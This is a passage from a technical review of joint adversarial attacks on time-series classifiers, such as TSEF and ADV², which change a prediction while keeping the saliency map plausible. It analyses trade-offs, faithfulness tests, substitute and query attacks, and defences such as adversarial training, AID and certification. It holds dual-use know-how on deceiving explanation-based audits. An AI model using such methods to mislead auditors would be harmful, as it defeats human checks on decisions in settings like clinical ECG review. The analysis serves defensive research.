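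That is a small loss. With TimeX++ on SeqComb-MV, the AUPRC has a reported uncertainty of 0.006, and replacing ADV² with TSEF raises the AUPRC by 0.031. Within the range of the sweep, the choice of attack mattered more than the weight.

However, a hundredfold increase in the classification weight has a smaller effect than it sounds. In a two-class problem, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the lead $m$ is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of the target class. At high confidence, $1 - p$ is close to $e^{-m}$. If the opposing gradient from the explanation term stays constant, $\lambda_{\mathrm{cls}}\, e^{-m}$ must stay constant too, so multiplying the weight by 100 increases the lead by $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. This raises the target probability from 0.90 to 0.999, where the weighted classification gradient is back to its original size. A small fall in AUPRC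 over this range is compatible with a much larger fall for series that are hard to flip at all.

The averages can also fall even if the maps for series that flip get no worse. Suppose alignment averages 0.80 on series that keep their label and 0.70 on series that flip. If the average covers both groups, it falls from 0.76 to 0.72 as label success rises from 40% to 80%, only because more series flip. Wang and colleagues report label success and alignment as separate scores. A joint score would remove this ambiguity by measuring the share of inputs that both get the target label and have an alignment above a set cutoff. It would also be closer to what an explanation-based audit faces.

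A flat sweep is also hard to interpret. In *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024), an attack on graph explanations was tested with trade-off weights from 0.000001 to 10. The change in explanation accuracy, the change in predicted probability and the budget used hardly varied across that range. The two aims may barely conflict there, or one term may dominate the search at every weight tested, in which case the sweep sampled only one end of the frontier.

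### Whether the cost is inherent

Wang and colleagues say their curves confirm an "inherent" trade-off, but in the main text they also say that explanation constraints "do not inherently prevent" targeted manipulation. Both can be true if the trade-off is real but small enough for an attacker to accept.

The direction of the curves is weak evidence, because exact minimisation of a weighted sum produces it for any pair of losses. Let $E$ be the explanation-alignment loss and $C$ the classification loss. Let series 1 minimise the sum at weight $\lambda_1$, and series 2 at a larger weight $\lambda_2$. Each is at least as good as the other at its own weight:

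$$E_1 + \lambda_1 C_1 \le E_2 + \lambda_1 C_2, \qquad E_2 + \lambda_2 C_2 \le E_1 + \lambda_2 C_1 .$$

Adding the two and cancelling gives $(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)(C_2 - C_1) \le 0$, so $C_2 \le C_1$. The first inequality then gives $E_1 \le E_2$. A larger weight therefore cannot raise the classification loss or bring the map closer to the reference. ASR and AUPRC are not the losses themselves, so the result does not carry over to them exactly, but opposite trends should still be expected. Curves that actually fall suggest that no single series is best for both aims, but they do not measure how large the conflict is.

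The arguments from completeness support the trade-off better, at least for Integrated Gradients. Zhang and colleagues derive a bound of the same kind, using the clean input as the baseline for the attacked one. They conclude that the two aims conflict fundamentally, but also explain why attacks can succeed anyway. If changing the predicted class requires the probability to rise by 0.2 and an auditor tolerates a total map change of 1, the bound leaves plenty of room for an attack. The explanation can become less convincing as the attack on the prediction gets stronger and still pass the audit.

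However, TSEF's better search improved both scores when Wang and colleagues compared it with PGD and ADV² on classifiers built on TimesFM 2.5, a large pretrained time-series model. On SeqComb-UV, the single-channel version of SeqComb-MV, PGD reached an ASR of 0.662 and an AUPRC of 0.273. ADV² reached 0.624 and 0.283, which looks like a trade of label success for alignment. TSEF reached 0.787 and 0.326. The drop in ASR from PGD to ADV² could be noise, since the reported uncertainties are about 0.04, but the gain from PGD to TSEF is about three times as large as that drop.

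PGD had lower label success than TSEF, even though it ignores the saliency map and may use any perturbation within the budget, including the ones TSEF found. An exact prediction-only attack could never flip fewer labels than a joint attack with the same budget, so PGD must have missed perturbations that would have worked. ADV² presumably missed some too, since it runs the same kind of updates on a harder loss. Part of the apparent trade-off between label success and a convincing map therefore came from imperfect search.

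Some of this may be because the attacks ran for different numbers of steps. TSEF runs 100 rounds, each with 10 mask updates and 20 filter updates, for a total of about 3,000. Wang and colleagues chose 100, 200 or 300 iterations for PGD and ADV². In the original image experiments, Zhang and colleagues capped PGD and ADV² at 1,000 iterations, but both flipped nearly every label, so any drop in label success from also targeting the explanation would not have been visible.

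TSEF's better results do not rule out an inherent conflict between a wrong prediction and a convincing explanation either. They show only that PGD and ADV² fell short of the best achievable trade-off. TSEF may fall short of it too, since its filter cannot produce every perturbation that the budget permits.

Computing exact frontiers on small models would separate the two explanations. In a small ReLU network, a plain gradient map of the raw class score is constant within each linear region. The target label and the budget are linear conditions there, so a linear program can check whether a region contains a series that meets both. The smallest map distance among the regions that pass is the exact optimum. Any gap between an attack's result and that optimum comes from the search, and the rest of the trade-off comes from the classifier, the explainer and the budget. This method does not work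 for the transformers in the TSEF study, because their attention layers make the class scores curved, so there are no linear regions to check.

On larger models, researchers could give every attack the same number of gradient evaluations and increase that number until the scores stop improving. They would also need an attack on the map alone, which is missing from the comparison by Wang and colleagues. Without it, no one knows how good the map could have been if the label had not mattered. Comparing with the clean map does not settle this, because an attack that improves on the clean map might have improved it further if it had not also had to change the label. On LowVar with TimeX++, for example, the AUPRC against the planted region was 0.786 after small random changes and 0.845 after TSEF, which also flipped most labels.

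Wang and colleagues tested only $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Results at several budgets would show whether the remaining trade-off comes from a tight limit on the perturbation or persists when the limit is looser.

### Frontier studies of other attacks

Researchers use multi-objective methods in adversarial attacks, but usually with other aims. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026), a survey, describes attacks on speech recognition that balance transcription errors against acoustic similarity, and triggers hidden in training data that balance effectiveness against stealth. *MOS-Attack* (2025) optimises several loss functions at once, but all of them are proxies for the same goal, a wrong prediction.

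*Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power* (2022) is the closest precedent for a study of the trade-off frontier in joint attacks. It searches for altered images that a classifier labels differently and plots approximate frontiers over the size of the change, its effect on the classifier and the plausibility of the image. Replacing plausibility with saliency-map distance would give the plot missing from the debate over joint attacks.

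Two image attacks are closer to this subject, but they change the saliency map while keeping the prediction. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses an evolutionary search that needs only the output probabilities and the maps, but it combines both aims into one score and so doesn't produce a trade-off frontier. *eXIAA* (2025) reports the change in the explanation and the loss of confidence in the original class at several attack strengths. At equal settings, the vision transformer ViT-B16 showed a larger change in its explanations and a smaller loss of confidence than the other classifiers. The trade-off therefore depends on the classifier, at least for this method and its goal of keeping the prediction.

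### What changes the price

A larger budget can only improve the frontier. In the four-step example, the best share of step 1 under label B rises from 0.56 at a budget of 0.1 to the clean value of 0.625 at a budget of 0.5, where the conflict disappears. The effect of the budget has been measured on other data but is only inferred for time series. Boopathy and colleagues found that the discrepancy in image maps fell only slowly as the budget grew, particularly when they counted both classes' maps. In *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, gains levelled off beyond a budget of 10.

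Distance to the decision boundary should similarly matter, because a series close to the boundary needs little change to flip its label, which leaves more of the budget for the map. The bound by Boopathy and colleagues is consistent with this, since it grows with the lead of the original class. Wang and colleagues do not break down their results by this lead, and their per-dataset results cannot replace such a breakdown. On Epilepsy, another of their datasets, TSEF reached an AUPRC of 0.912 with TimeX++ but flipped only 20% of the labels. If the AUPRC is averaged over all series, it mostly describes maps of series that kept their label.

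No experiment has varied only the number of channels. SeqComb-UV has one channel and SeqComb-MV has four, and both have the same four classes and 200 time steps. Against TimeX++, TSEF did better on the four-channel version in both ASR (0.789 versus 0.568) and AUPRC (0.661 versus 0.577). Against Integrated Gradients, ASR also rose, but AUPRC fell from 0.437 to 0.334. These AUPRC values are not fully comparable, since a random ranking would score about 0.15 on one channel and 0.04 on four. Each dataset also has its own trained classifier.

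Wang and colleagues single out SeqComb-MV for its mild trade-off, although it has 800 points per series and LowVar has 400. The sweep therefore does not support a simple rule that more points make the conflict worse, which the "high-dimensional paradox" might suggest. The two datasets also differ in what defines their classes, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of dimension. A clean test would be to add uninformative channels to one dataset and retrain the classifier after each addition.

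A smoother explainer could help or hinder the attacker, depending on the reference explanation. Suppose that a map never changes by more than $K$ times the change in the input:

$$\|H(\tilde{X}) - H(X)\| \le K\, \|\tilde{X} - X\| .$$

When $K$ is small, almost any perturbation within the budget leaves the original map largely intact, so having to preserve that map barely restricts an attacker. Imposing a distant map may be impossible. This follows from the inequality, but no experiment on time series has varied an explainer's smoothness while holding everything else fixed. Comparing the scores of TimeX++ and Integrated Gradients can't isolate the effect of smoothness because the two methods differ in too many other ways.

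The trade-off also depends on where the evidence for the two classes lies. In LowVar, classes 0 and 1 both depend on a steady stretch in the same channel and differ only in its average level, so the same highlighted region can suit both labels. Moving from class 0 to class 2 shifts the evidence to the other channel. Wang and colleagues draw the target at random from the remaining classes and report the average. Separating the results by whether the target's evidence lies in the same channel would test this inference without any new attack.

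## Whether an unchanged explanation of a changed prediction is false

A saliency map can look right to a person without highlighting what the classifier used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone acts on it, for example when a judge takes it as the model's actual reasons for predicting that a defendant will reoffend.

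A joint attack that keeps the saliency map in place fools an auditor who checks plausibility or stability. The alignment score cannot establish whether the map has also become unfaithful. On the synthetic and ECG data, which have annotations, the AUPRC compares the map with the region that defines the original class. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that comparisons with human-provided labels measure plausibility, because they reflect what people think the model should use. A high AUPRC after an attack shows that the map still marks the original region, but not that the classifier has stopped using it.

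### The decoupling claim

Wang and colleagues say that their attack decouples prediction from explanation by forcing a chosen label while the explainer highlights a plausible rationale for the original class. This correctly describes the two outputs. The stronger claim that the saliency map no longer describes the decision needs a further assumption.

Jacovi and Goldberg found that many existing tests rely on that assumption, which they state as follows: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. It follows that "interpretations of dissimilar decisions should be dissimilar". Under this assumption, an attacked series should have a different saliency map from the original, because the two series are similar but get different labels. Jacovi and Goldberg leave open whether the assumption is valid.

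Ordinary stability tests do not show how much a saliency map should change when the label changes. *CoLaX* (2026), for example, tests a time-series explainer under noise, time shifts and rescaling, and reports average rank correlations above 0.96 between the maps, but it keeps only the altered series whose label stays the same.

### Class pairs that share their evidence

An unchanged explanation of a changed prediction can still be true, because a classifier can reach a different decision from different values in the same part of the series. A saliency map shows only which part mattered, not the values there. In several of the datasets Wang and colleagues used, many attacks require this kind of change.

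| Dataset | Original class | Targets with evidence in the same place | Other targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqComb | Two rises, two falls, or one of each | The other two of these three | Null class |
| ECG | Left or right bundle branch block | The other block | Normal |
| LowVar | Any of the four | One, on the same sensor | Two, on the other sensor |

In SeqComb, changing "two rises" into "two falls" leaves the evidence in the same two segments. Similarly, cardiologists identify both left and right bundle branch block, which are faults in the heart's electrical conduction, from the QRS complex, the sharp spike in each beat. If the label changes from left to right block and the map stays on the QRS complex, the map may correctly describe the new, wrong decision.

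An example that Wang and colleagues show from LowVar has the same weakness. The joint attack changes the predicted label from class 0 to class 1, while the saliency map stays on the steady stretch that defines both classes. PGD reaches the same label with a map scattered over the series. That map could be the faithful one if PGD's scattered changes produced the label. It could also be wrong because PGD moved the series away from the training data, since *TimeSAE* reports that many explainers are sensitive to such shifts.

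A small example shows how both a faithful and an unfaithful map can stay in place. Suppose a classifier uses the slopes $a$ and $b$ of two segments and one value $u$ outside them:

$$z = a + b - 4u .$$

The classifier outputs "two rises" if $z$ is positive and "two falls" if $z$ is negative. The clean series has $a = b = 0.05$ and $u = 0$, so $z = 0.1$. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the three inputs the scores (0.05, 0.05, 0).

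One attacker reverses both slopes to −0.05. The score $z$ falls to −0.1 and the label becomes "two falls". The explainer now explains $-z$, the score for that class, and returns the same map as before, (0.05, 0.05, 0), which is correct both times.

Another attacker leaves the slopes unchanged and raises $u$ to 0.05. This also gives $z = -0.1$, but the scores for "two falls" are now (−0.05, −0.05, 0.2). If the attacker had manipulated a different explainer so that it still marked the two segments, that explainer's map would leave out the only input that supports the label.

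The datasets alone do not show which of these happened, because a network may not rely on the region that defines the class. An attacker with a budget of a tenth of the series' range may also be unable to turn a visible rise into a fall, and may instead rely on small changes that only the network detects. Shared evidence therefore makes it possible for an unchanged map to be faithful, but does not prove that TSEF's maps are faithful.

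### Why the auditor may be misled either way

The best reply to this objection is that an audit can fail even when the saliency map is faithful. The map shows where the evidence lies but not which class it supports. A clinician who sees the label "right bundle branch block" and a highlight on the QRS complex may take the highlight as confirmation, even if the beat shows a left bundle branch block. Wang and colleagues warn against treating a stable explanation as a sign of a robust decision, and their warning holds whether or not the map is faithful.

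*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) supports this reply by treating plausibility as an aim of whoever gives the explanation, not as a property of the explanation. It also lists persuasion among the uses of human explanations. In a joint attack, the attacker chooses the map to persuade, and a true map can do that as well as a false one.

The audit is also weak because an explainer can hardly fail it. One that marked the QRS complex of every beat, regardless of the classifier, would pass. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check must be able to refute an explanation. It cites earlier work showing that a method explains nothing about a model if its output stays the same after the model's weights are randomised.

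However, the reply applies mainly to an auditor who looks only at the position of the highlight. With a faithful map, a cardiologist who examines the highlighted spike may notice that its shape does not fit the label, whereas an unfaithful map would send her to a part of the beat that did not cause the error. The distinction also affects the remedy, because a more faithful explainer would expose an attack that hides its evidence but not one that changes the evidence in place.

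### Removing the highlighted region

Wang and colleagues do not report any of the following tests on attacked inputs. The most direct test is to remove the highlighted region from the attacked series and check whether the classifier still predicts the target label. In the small example, removing a value means setting it to zero.

| Attack | $z$ | $z$ without the two segments | $z$ without $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
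| Slopes reversed | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| $u$ raised | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.10 |

If the attacker reversed the slopes, removing the two segments takes away all support for "two falls". If the attacker raised $u$, the label stays the same after that removal and its lead grows, while removing $u$ restores the original label. A saliency map that marks the two segments passes the test in the first case and fails it in the second.

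On real series, the choice of replacement values can determine the result. Setting a stretch to zero in LowVar makes it perfectly steady, which is the kind of pattern the classifier is trained to detect. In SeqComb, removing both segments leaves something like a null series, so a series attacked to be classified as null keeps that label whether or not the map is faithful. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) warns that a classifier's biases can influence such tests.

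Meng and colleagues avoid artificial values by training a generative model to fill the gap with values that are plausible given the rest of the series. With $x_r$ for the removed points and $x_{\setminus r}$ for the others, they average the classifier's output over many fillings:

$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_r^* \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\big[\, p(c \mid x_r^*, x_{\setminus r}) \,\big] .$$

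For an attacked series, the remaining points still carry the attacker's changes, so the filled-in values may be less reliable.

The test also needs a control that removes random regions of the same size and shape as the highlighted one, because an input that an attack has pushed just over the decision boundary may revert to its original label after almost any disturbance. The result supports the map only if removing the highlighted region causes a larger loss of the target label than removing the random regions.

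If the label stays the same after the highlighted region is removed, the result is not conclusive either, because the rest of the input may contain the same evidence. Meng and colleagues give the example of a classifier that outputs 1 only if all three of its binary inputs are 1. For the input (0, 0, 1), changing either zero alone leaves the output at 0, but changing both flips it to 1. A second test, which keeps the highlighted region and replaces everything else, can help by showing whether the target label remains. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the two measures as comprehensiveness, the effect of removing the highlighted parts, and sufficiency, the effect of keeping only those parts.

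Such tests give degrees of faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to a yes-or-no verdict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions, so running several makes sense. Faithfulness results should be kept separate from stability scores, because in a joint attack a high robustness score could mask low faithfulness if the two were combined. XMA, the explainer in *Unified Time Series Explanations via Amortized Optimization and Instance-level Multi-Expert Knowledge Distillation*, does combine them, selecting a map for each series by a single score for faithfulness and robustness.

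### Comparing the map with the perturbation

Researchers also have the clean series, so they can check how much of the perturbation lies inside the highlighted region. The size of a change at a point does not reliably indicate its effect on the class score, but Integrated Gradients, with the clean series as its baseline, can divide the total change in that score among the altered points.

For TSEF, this comparison could show that the saliency map highlights the segments that the attack edited. The attack searches for segments that influence both the label and the map. If it mostly edits the segments that define the class, a map concentrated there may well be accurate.

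However, the comparison identifies what caused the change, which can differ from the evidence for the new label. Suppose the clean series in the small example has $u = 0.02$, so that $z = 0.02$. An attacker who lowers $a$ from 0.05 to 0.02 brings $z$ to −0.01 and flips the label. The attacker changed only the first segment, but the only support for "two falls" comes from $u$, which lies outside it. A faithful map of the new decision would mark $u$, so a mismatch with the perturbation does not prove that a map is false.

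### What AMEE could show

*Robust Explainer Recommendation for Time Series Classification* (Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2023) presents AMEE, a test for time-series explainers. AMEE trains several accurate classifiers, called referees, on the original training data. It replaces the time steps ranked highest in a saliency map with random noise or average values from the dataset, and measures how far the referees' accuracy falls. It repeats this for larger shares of the series and combines the results into a score from 0 to 1, called explanation power. In one example ranking, a map of the known informative region scored 1.00, a random map scored 0.00, and a map from the gradient-based method GradientSHAP scored 0.06.

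AMEE measures whether a region is informative for the task, not whether a particular classifier used it. The referee classifiers may still assign an attacked series to its true class. A saliency map that highlights the original region would then score well even if the attacked classifier had relied on something else.

To test faithfulness, researchers could use only the attacked classifier and count how often it still predicts the target label as noise covers more of the series. Running this test alongside the one with independent classifiers would be more informative. If noise in the highlighted region hurt the independent classifiers' performance but affected the target label no more than noise elsewhere, the map would explain the original class and not the wrong decision. That would support the stronger reading of the decoupling claim.

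Wang and colleagues used AMEE's noise only as a baseline attack on clean series. They altered the 10% of time steps that the saliency map ranked highest and counted how often the classifier output a randomly drawn target label. On LowVar with TimeX++, it did so for about 6% of series. Because the noise does not depend on which of the three possible targets was drawn, the label must have changed for about 18% of series. That is low for time steps that should matter most to the classification, but they applied the perturbation budget to all attacks, so much of the original signal probably remained.

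### Separating the class pairs

Reporting results separately for class pairs that share evidence and pairs that do not would also test the objection. If the saliency maps stayed the same only for pairs that share evidence, the objection would explain much of the apparent decoupling.

For LowVar, the averages that Wang and colleagues published already limit how different the two groups can be. Because the targets are random, about a third of the attacks stay on the same sensor. Even if all of these succeeded, TSEF's overall success rate of 0.848 with TimeX++ means that the rate for attacks that cross to the other sensor would be at least

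$$\frac{0.848 - 0.333}{0.667} \approx 0.77 .$$

Applying the same reasoning to the overall AUPRC of 0.845 gives an average of at least 0.77 for the cross-sensor attacks. Even if every failed cross-sensor attack had a perfect map, the successful ones would average at least about 0.70. Shared evidence therefore cannot explain the TimeX++ result on LowVar. For Integrated Gradients, the equivalent minimum is 0.12, below the average of 0.19 under PGD, so the published averages do not rule out shared evidence.

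The saliency map is most likely to be unfaithful in the successful cross-sensor attacks, because it stays on one sensor while the evidence that defines the new class belongs on the other. But the classifier may have chosen the new label partly because the attack disrupted the original stretch, and then highlighting that stretch would be partly right. Removing the stretch from these series would be the most informative first test.

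## What the attacker must know, and which defences exist

TSEF requires the gradients of both the classifier and the explainer, which a developer of a monitoring system has but an outsider who can only submit recordings does not.

### Explainers based on sampling

LIME and KernelSHAP are widely used explainers that do not rely on gradients. They make many copies of the input with random parts removed, record the classifier's output on each copy, and fit a simple additive model to the results. The coefficients of that model are the importance scores. Wang and colleagues say that TSEF does not apply directly to such explainers, and that an attacker would need other methods, such as queries or a substitute model.

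The obstacle may be smaller than it sounds. Suppose the explainer sets removed values to zero and fits its model by weighted least squares. With a fixed set of masks $m_k$, each importance score is then a weighted sum of classifier outputs,

$$A_j = \sum_k w_{jk}\, f_c(m_k \odot X) ,$$

where the weights $w_{jk}$ depend only on the masks. If the classifier has gradients, so does this sum. The explainer draws new masks on every run, however, so an attacker could control the map only on average. Wang and colleagues did not test this case.

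A dishonest supplier can also deceive these explainers without altering any input. The altered copies that the explainers generate look unlike real data. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Slack and colleagues used this to build classifiers that behave differently on such copies, which hides how they treat real inputs.

### Attacking through a substitute

An attacker without access to the real system can train a similar classifier and explainer, attack those, and submit the altered series to the real system. Wang and colleagues tested this on LowVar with two independently trained pairs, one transformer with TimeX and another with TimeX++. They optimised each attack against one pair and measured its effect on the other. The last two rows of the table give results without transfer, for comparison.

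| Attack | ASR, TimeX++ to TimeX | AUPRC, TimeX++ to TimeX | ASR, TimeX to TimeX++ | AUPRC, TimeX to TimeX++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.655 | 0.218 | 0.673 | 0.256 |
| ADV² | 0.651 | 0.275 | 0.668 | 0.339 |
| TSEF | 0.669 | 0.361 | 0.677 | 0.422 |
| TSEF, full access to the second pair | 0.835 | 0.751 | 0.848 | 0.845 |
| Random changes to the second pair's input | 0.011 | 0.632 | 0.014 | 0.786 |

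TSEF's label changes transfer better than its control over the saliency map. In both directions, it keeps about 80% of its full-access success rate but only about half of its alignment score. The drop in success rate probably comes from the change of classifier, because PGD, which ignores the explainer, also drops from about 0.85 to about 0.66.

TSEF's control of the map contributes little even to the alignment that remains after transfer. With full access, TSEF's AUPRC exceeds PGD's by 0.54 for TimeX and 0.59 for TimeX++, but after transfer the advantage shrinks to 0.14 and 0.17. The transferred maps also match the planted region less well than maps do after random changes, so an auditor who knows how the explainer normally behaves on such data might notice that something is wrong.

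The test was fairly easy for the attacker because both classifiers were transformers and both explainers learned masks. It did not include Integrated Gradients or real recordings. Wang and colleagues describe it as evidence about substitutes, not as a fully black-box attack.

### Attacks that only send queries

An attacker can carry out a joint attack on images by querying the real classifier, without access to its explainer. In *Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*, Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2023) start with images crafted against a substitute classifier and its explainer. A genetic algorithm then recombines these images, using the real classifier's scores, until the classifier mislabels one. The attack succeeded on at least 95% of images with an average of about 150 queries, and the researchers report more than 80%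 similarity between the attacked and original saliency maps. Four methods of cleaning the input first, including median smoothing and image compression, left the success rate between 81% and 100%.

The algorithm ranks its candidates by classification loss, so the queries help only to change the label, and any similarity between the maps has to carry over from the substitute. Any wrong label also counts as a success, which is easier to achieve than a chosen one. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2023), a shorter companion paper by the same group, used CAM as the explainer for both the substitute and the real classifier. An attacker who guessed the wrong type of explainer would probably have less control over the map, since Zhang and colleagues found that attacked maps transfer poorly between types.

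There appears to be no published joint attack on time series that uses only queries, and Wang and colleagues leave such an attack to future work. Some attacks that target only the label, such as BlackTreeS, already work without gradients.

Displaying saliency maps can make such attacks easier. *XSub* (2024) uses the displayed importance scores to choose which features of an input to replace, and needs only a constant number of queries to change the label. Hiding the maps from outsiders would remove this advantage, but people who audit the predictions still need to see them.

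### Adversarial training of the classifier

Wang and colleagues tested no defence against TSEF, and none of the studies below tested its defence against a joint attack on time series. Their evidence comes from images or from attacks that target only the label.

The most established defence is adversarial training, which teaches the classifier to keep the correct label on the worst perturbation that an attack can find:

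$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon'} L_{\mathrm{cls}}\big(f_\theta(X + \delta),\, y\big)\Big] .$$

$\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters. During training, PGD or a similar attack approximates the inner maximum for each series, and the outer step adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on the attacked series.

This defence applies to joint attacks because every successful joint attack also changes the label. If no perturbation within the budget can produce the target label, the joint attack fails regardless of the saliency map. Training does not guarantee that no such perturbation exists, so an attacker with white-box access can compute new gradients on the trained classifier and look for perturbations that the training attack missed. Testing with PGD alone could overstate the protection, since TSEF flipped more labels than PGD in the TimesFM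 experiment on SeqComb-UV.

*Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (Belkhouja and Doppa, 2022) describes a further problem that time series pose. Limiting the change at each point does not ensure that a series keeps its meaning, so a perturbation within the limit can turn it into a genuine example of another class. Training on that series with its original label would then teach the classifier a wrong label. Belkhouja and Doppa report that this kind of adversarial training can lower accuracy on real data, and that some perturbed series were further from their originals than series from different classes are from each other.

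Suppose two classes of heartbeat differ only by 0.3 millivolts in one segment, and the perturbation budget is 0.2 millivolts. The series halfway between them is 0.15 millivolts from each, so adversarial training requires the classifier to give it both labels, which no classifier can do.

Belkhouja and Doppa instead limit changes in statistics such as the mean, standard deviation and kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are). Their attack, TSA-STAT, optimises the coefficients of a polynomial that transforms the series within these limits. They report that training on the resulting series makes classifiers more robust. But TSEF does not have to preserve any of these statistics, so a classifier trained this way might still be vulnerable to it.

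### Training for stable attributions

Another approach adds the movement of the saliency map to the training loss. In a simplified form of Chen and colleagues' *Robust Attribution Regularization*, the classifier minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\Big[L_{\mathrm{cls}}\big(f(X), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon'} \|H(X + \delta) - H(X)\|_1\Big] ,$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. This makes sense against an attacker who keeps the label and tries to disturb the map. An attacker who changes the label and wants to keep the original map has the opposite need, and a defence that only stabilises the map does half of that attacker's work.

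A stable explainer hinders only an attacker who wants to change which part of the heartbeat the saliency map highlights. In the extreme case, the explainer returns the same map for every heartbeat, so an attacker who wants to preserve the map only has to change the prediction, as in an ordinary prediction-only attack.

For Integrated Gradients, the bounds from completeness mean that a stable map can also protect the label. If no perturbation within the budget changes any class's map by more than $\kappa$ in total, the original class's lead shrinks by at most $2\kappa$. A series with a lead of 3 therefore keeps its label if $\kappa$ is below 1.5.

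This protection needs stable maps for both classes, which fits the weak results Boopathy and colleagues got with a single-class penalty. It also needs a true upper limit on the movement, whereas training only reduces the largest movement that a search finds. The protection does not extend to TimeX or TimeX++.

Zeng, Kowsar and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Deep Networks Explanations with Robust Attribution Alignment*, use adversarial training to improve the explainer instead. They first train a twin of the classifier with the same architecture on attacked images. They compute the twin's gradient maps, average each one over noisy copies of the image, and train a small network to reproduce the averaged maps from the last convolutional features of the ordinary classifier. With $E$ for this network, $h$ for the features and $A^{\mathrm{twin}}$ for the twin's map, the loss is

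$$L_{\mathrm{cls}} + \lambda\, \|E(h) - A^{\mathrm{twin}}\|_2 .$$

They measured faithfulness by replacing the pixels each map ranked highest with an average value, retraining the classifier on the altered images and checking its accuracy. Lower accuracy indicates a more faithful map, because the classifier needed the pixels that were replaced. On CIFAR-10, with 80% of the pixels replaced, accuracy was 55% for their maps, 80% for Integrated Gradients and 82% for a random ranking. When they trained the same network on maps from an ordinary classifier instead of the robust twin, accuracy was 81%, hardly better than the random ranking.

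Zeng and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could manipulate these maps. They use the twin only to produce training maps and do not adversarially train the classifier that assigns the labels. The explainer is an ordinary network, so an attacker with white-box access can differentiate it directly, as ADV² does with RTS. Its maps could even help hide an attack if they imitate the twin's so closely that they stay the same when the ordinary classifier changes its label.

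Newer work such as *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* has the same problem, because it also treats a small change in the saliency map as robustness.

### Training the explainer to react

Zhang and colleagues tried the reverse in the ADV² paper. Their method, adversarial interpretation distillation (AID), trains the explainer to change its map when an attack changes the label. During training, they run ADV² on each image $X$ to obtain an attacked version $\tilde{X}$, and add the term

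$$-\,\|H(X) - H(\tilde{X})\|_1$$

to the explainer's usual loss. The minus sign rewards the explainer for giving the two images different maps.

AID was tested on RTS, the explainer that predicts its map with a separate network. ADV² could keep the maps for attacked images close to the originals on ordinary RTS, but not on RTS retrained with AID, where the maps were clearly different. The two versions behaved almost identically on unaltered images. The retrained explainer also reacted more strongly to random noise that caused misclassification.

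The label still changes under this defence, so detecting the attack depends on someone noticing a problem with the saliency map. An auditor with an earlier map for reference could see that the highlighted region has moved. Without one, the auditor would have to recognise the new map as odd, which an attacker might prevent by targeting a different but equally plausible region. AID rewards distance from the original map, which does not ensure that the new map marks the real evidence for the wrong label.

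False alarms are another concern, especially with noisy sensors. The noisy images that Zhang and colleagues show were all misclassified, so a hospital would still need to know how often the saliency map changes when noise leaves the label correct. Someone could also trigger alarms on purpose, since *eXIAA* changes the explanations of images in a single step, without white-box access, while keeping the predicted class.

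The same training could in principle work for TimeX++, whose extractor is also a trained network. Integrated Gradients has no parameters of its own, so the developer would have to retrain the classifier instead.

### Checking several explainers against each other

Zhang and colleagues also proposed showing the auditor maps from several explainers that work in different ways. They did not build this defence, but their transfer test gives it some support. Images crafted to preserve the MASK map had RTS maps that differed from the originals by 0.74 on average, compared with 0.22 after plain PGD, so a second explainer would have made that attack much more visible.

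The benefit depends on which explainers are combined. Images crafted against CAM had MASK maps within 0.18 of the originals and RTS maps within 0.13, compared with 0.28 and 0.22 for PGD. The attack therefore partly preserved the MASK and RTS maps even though it targeted only CAM.

An attacker who knows about the additional explainers can include them all in the loss:

$$\sum_{k} \mu_k\, d\big(H_k(\tilde{X}),\, A'_k\big) + \lambda\, L_{\mathrm{cls}}\big(f(\tilde{X}),\, y'\big) ,$$

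where each explainer $H_k$ has its own reference $A'_k$ and weight $\mu_k$. Every extra explainer can only reduce the number of altered series that pass the audit, but nobody has measured by how much. Low transfer does not answer this question, because it describes an attacker who ignores the other explainers.

Wang and colleagues tested transfer from TimeX++ to TimeX on time series, but they changed the classifier as well as the explainer. Their result therefore probably overstates how well running TimeX alongside TimeX++ on the same classifier would expose an attack on TimeX++.

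Explainers also disagree when nobody is attacking. On SeqComb-MV, after random changes that produced the target label for only about 9% of series, the AUPRC for recovering the planted region was 0.45 for TimeX++, 0.17 for Integrated Gradients and 0.14 for TimeX. Maps with such different scores for the same region cannot agree closely. A detector that flagged any disagreement would therefore raise constant false alarms, and a higher threshold would let the attacker cause more disagreement without being detected.

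### Certifying the label

A certificate is a proof that the label stays the same everywhere within some distance $r$ of a series:

$$\arg\max_c f_c(X') = \arg\max_c f_c(X) \quad \text{for all } X' \text{ with } \|X' - X\|_\infty \le r .$$

If $r$ is at least the attacker's budget $\varepsilon'$, no series within the attacker's reach has the target label. The constrained problem that the joint attack tries to solve then has no solution, regardless of which reference explanation the attacker chooses or how easily the attacker can fool the explainer.

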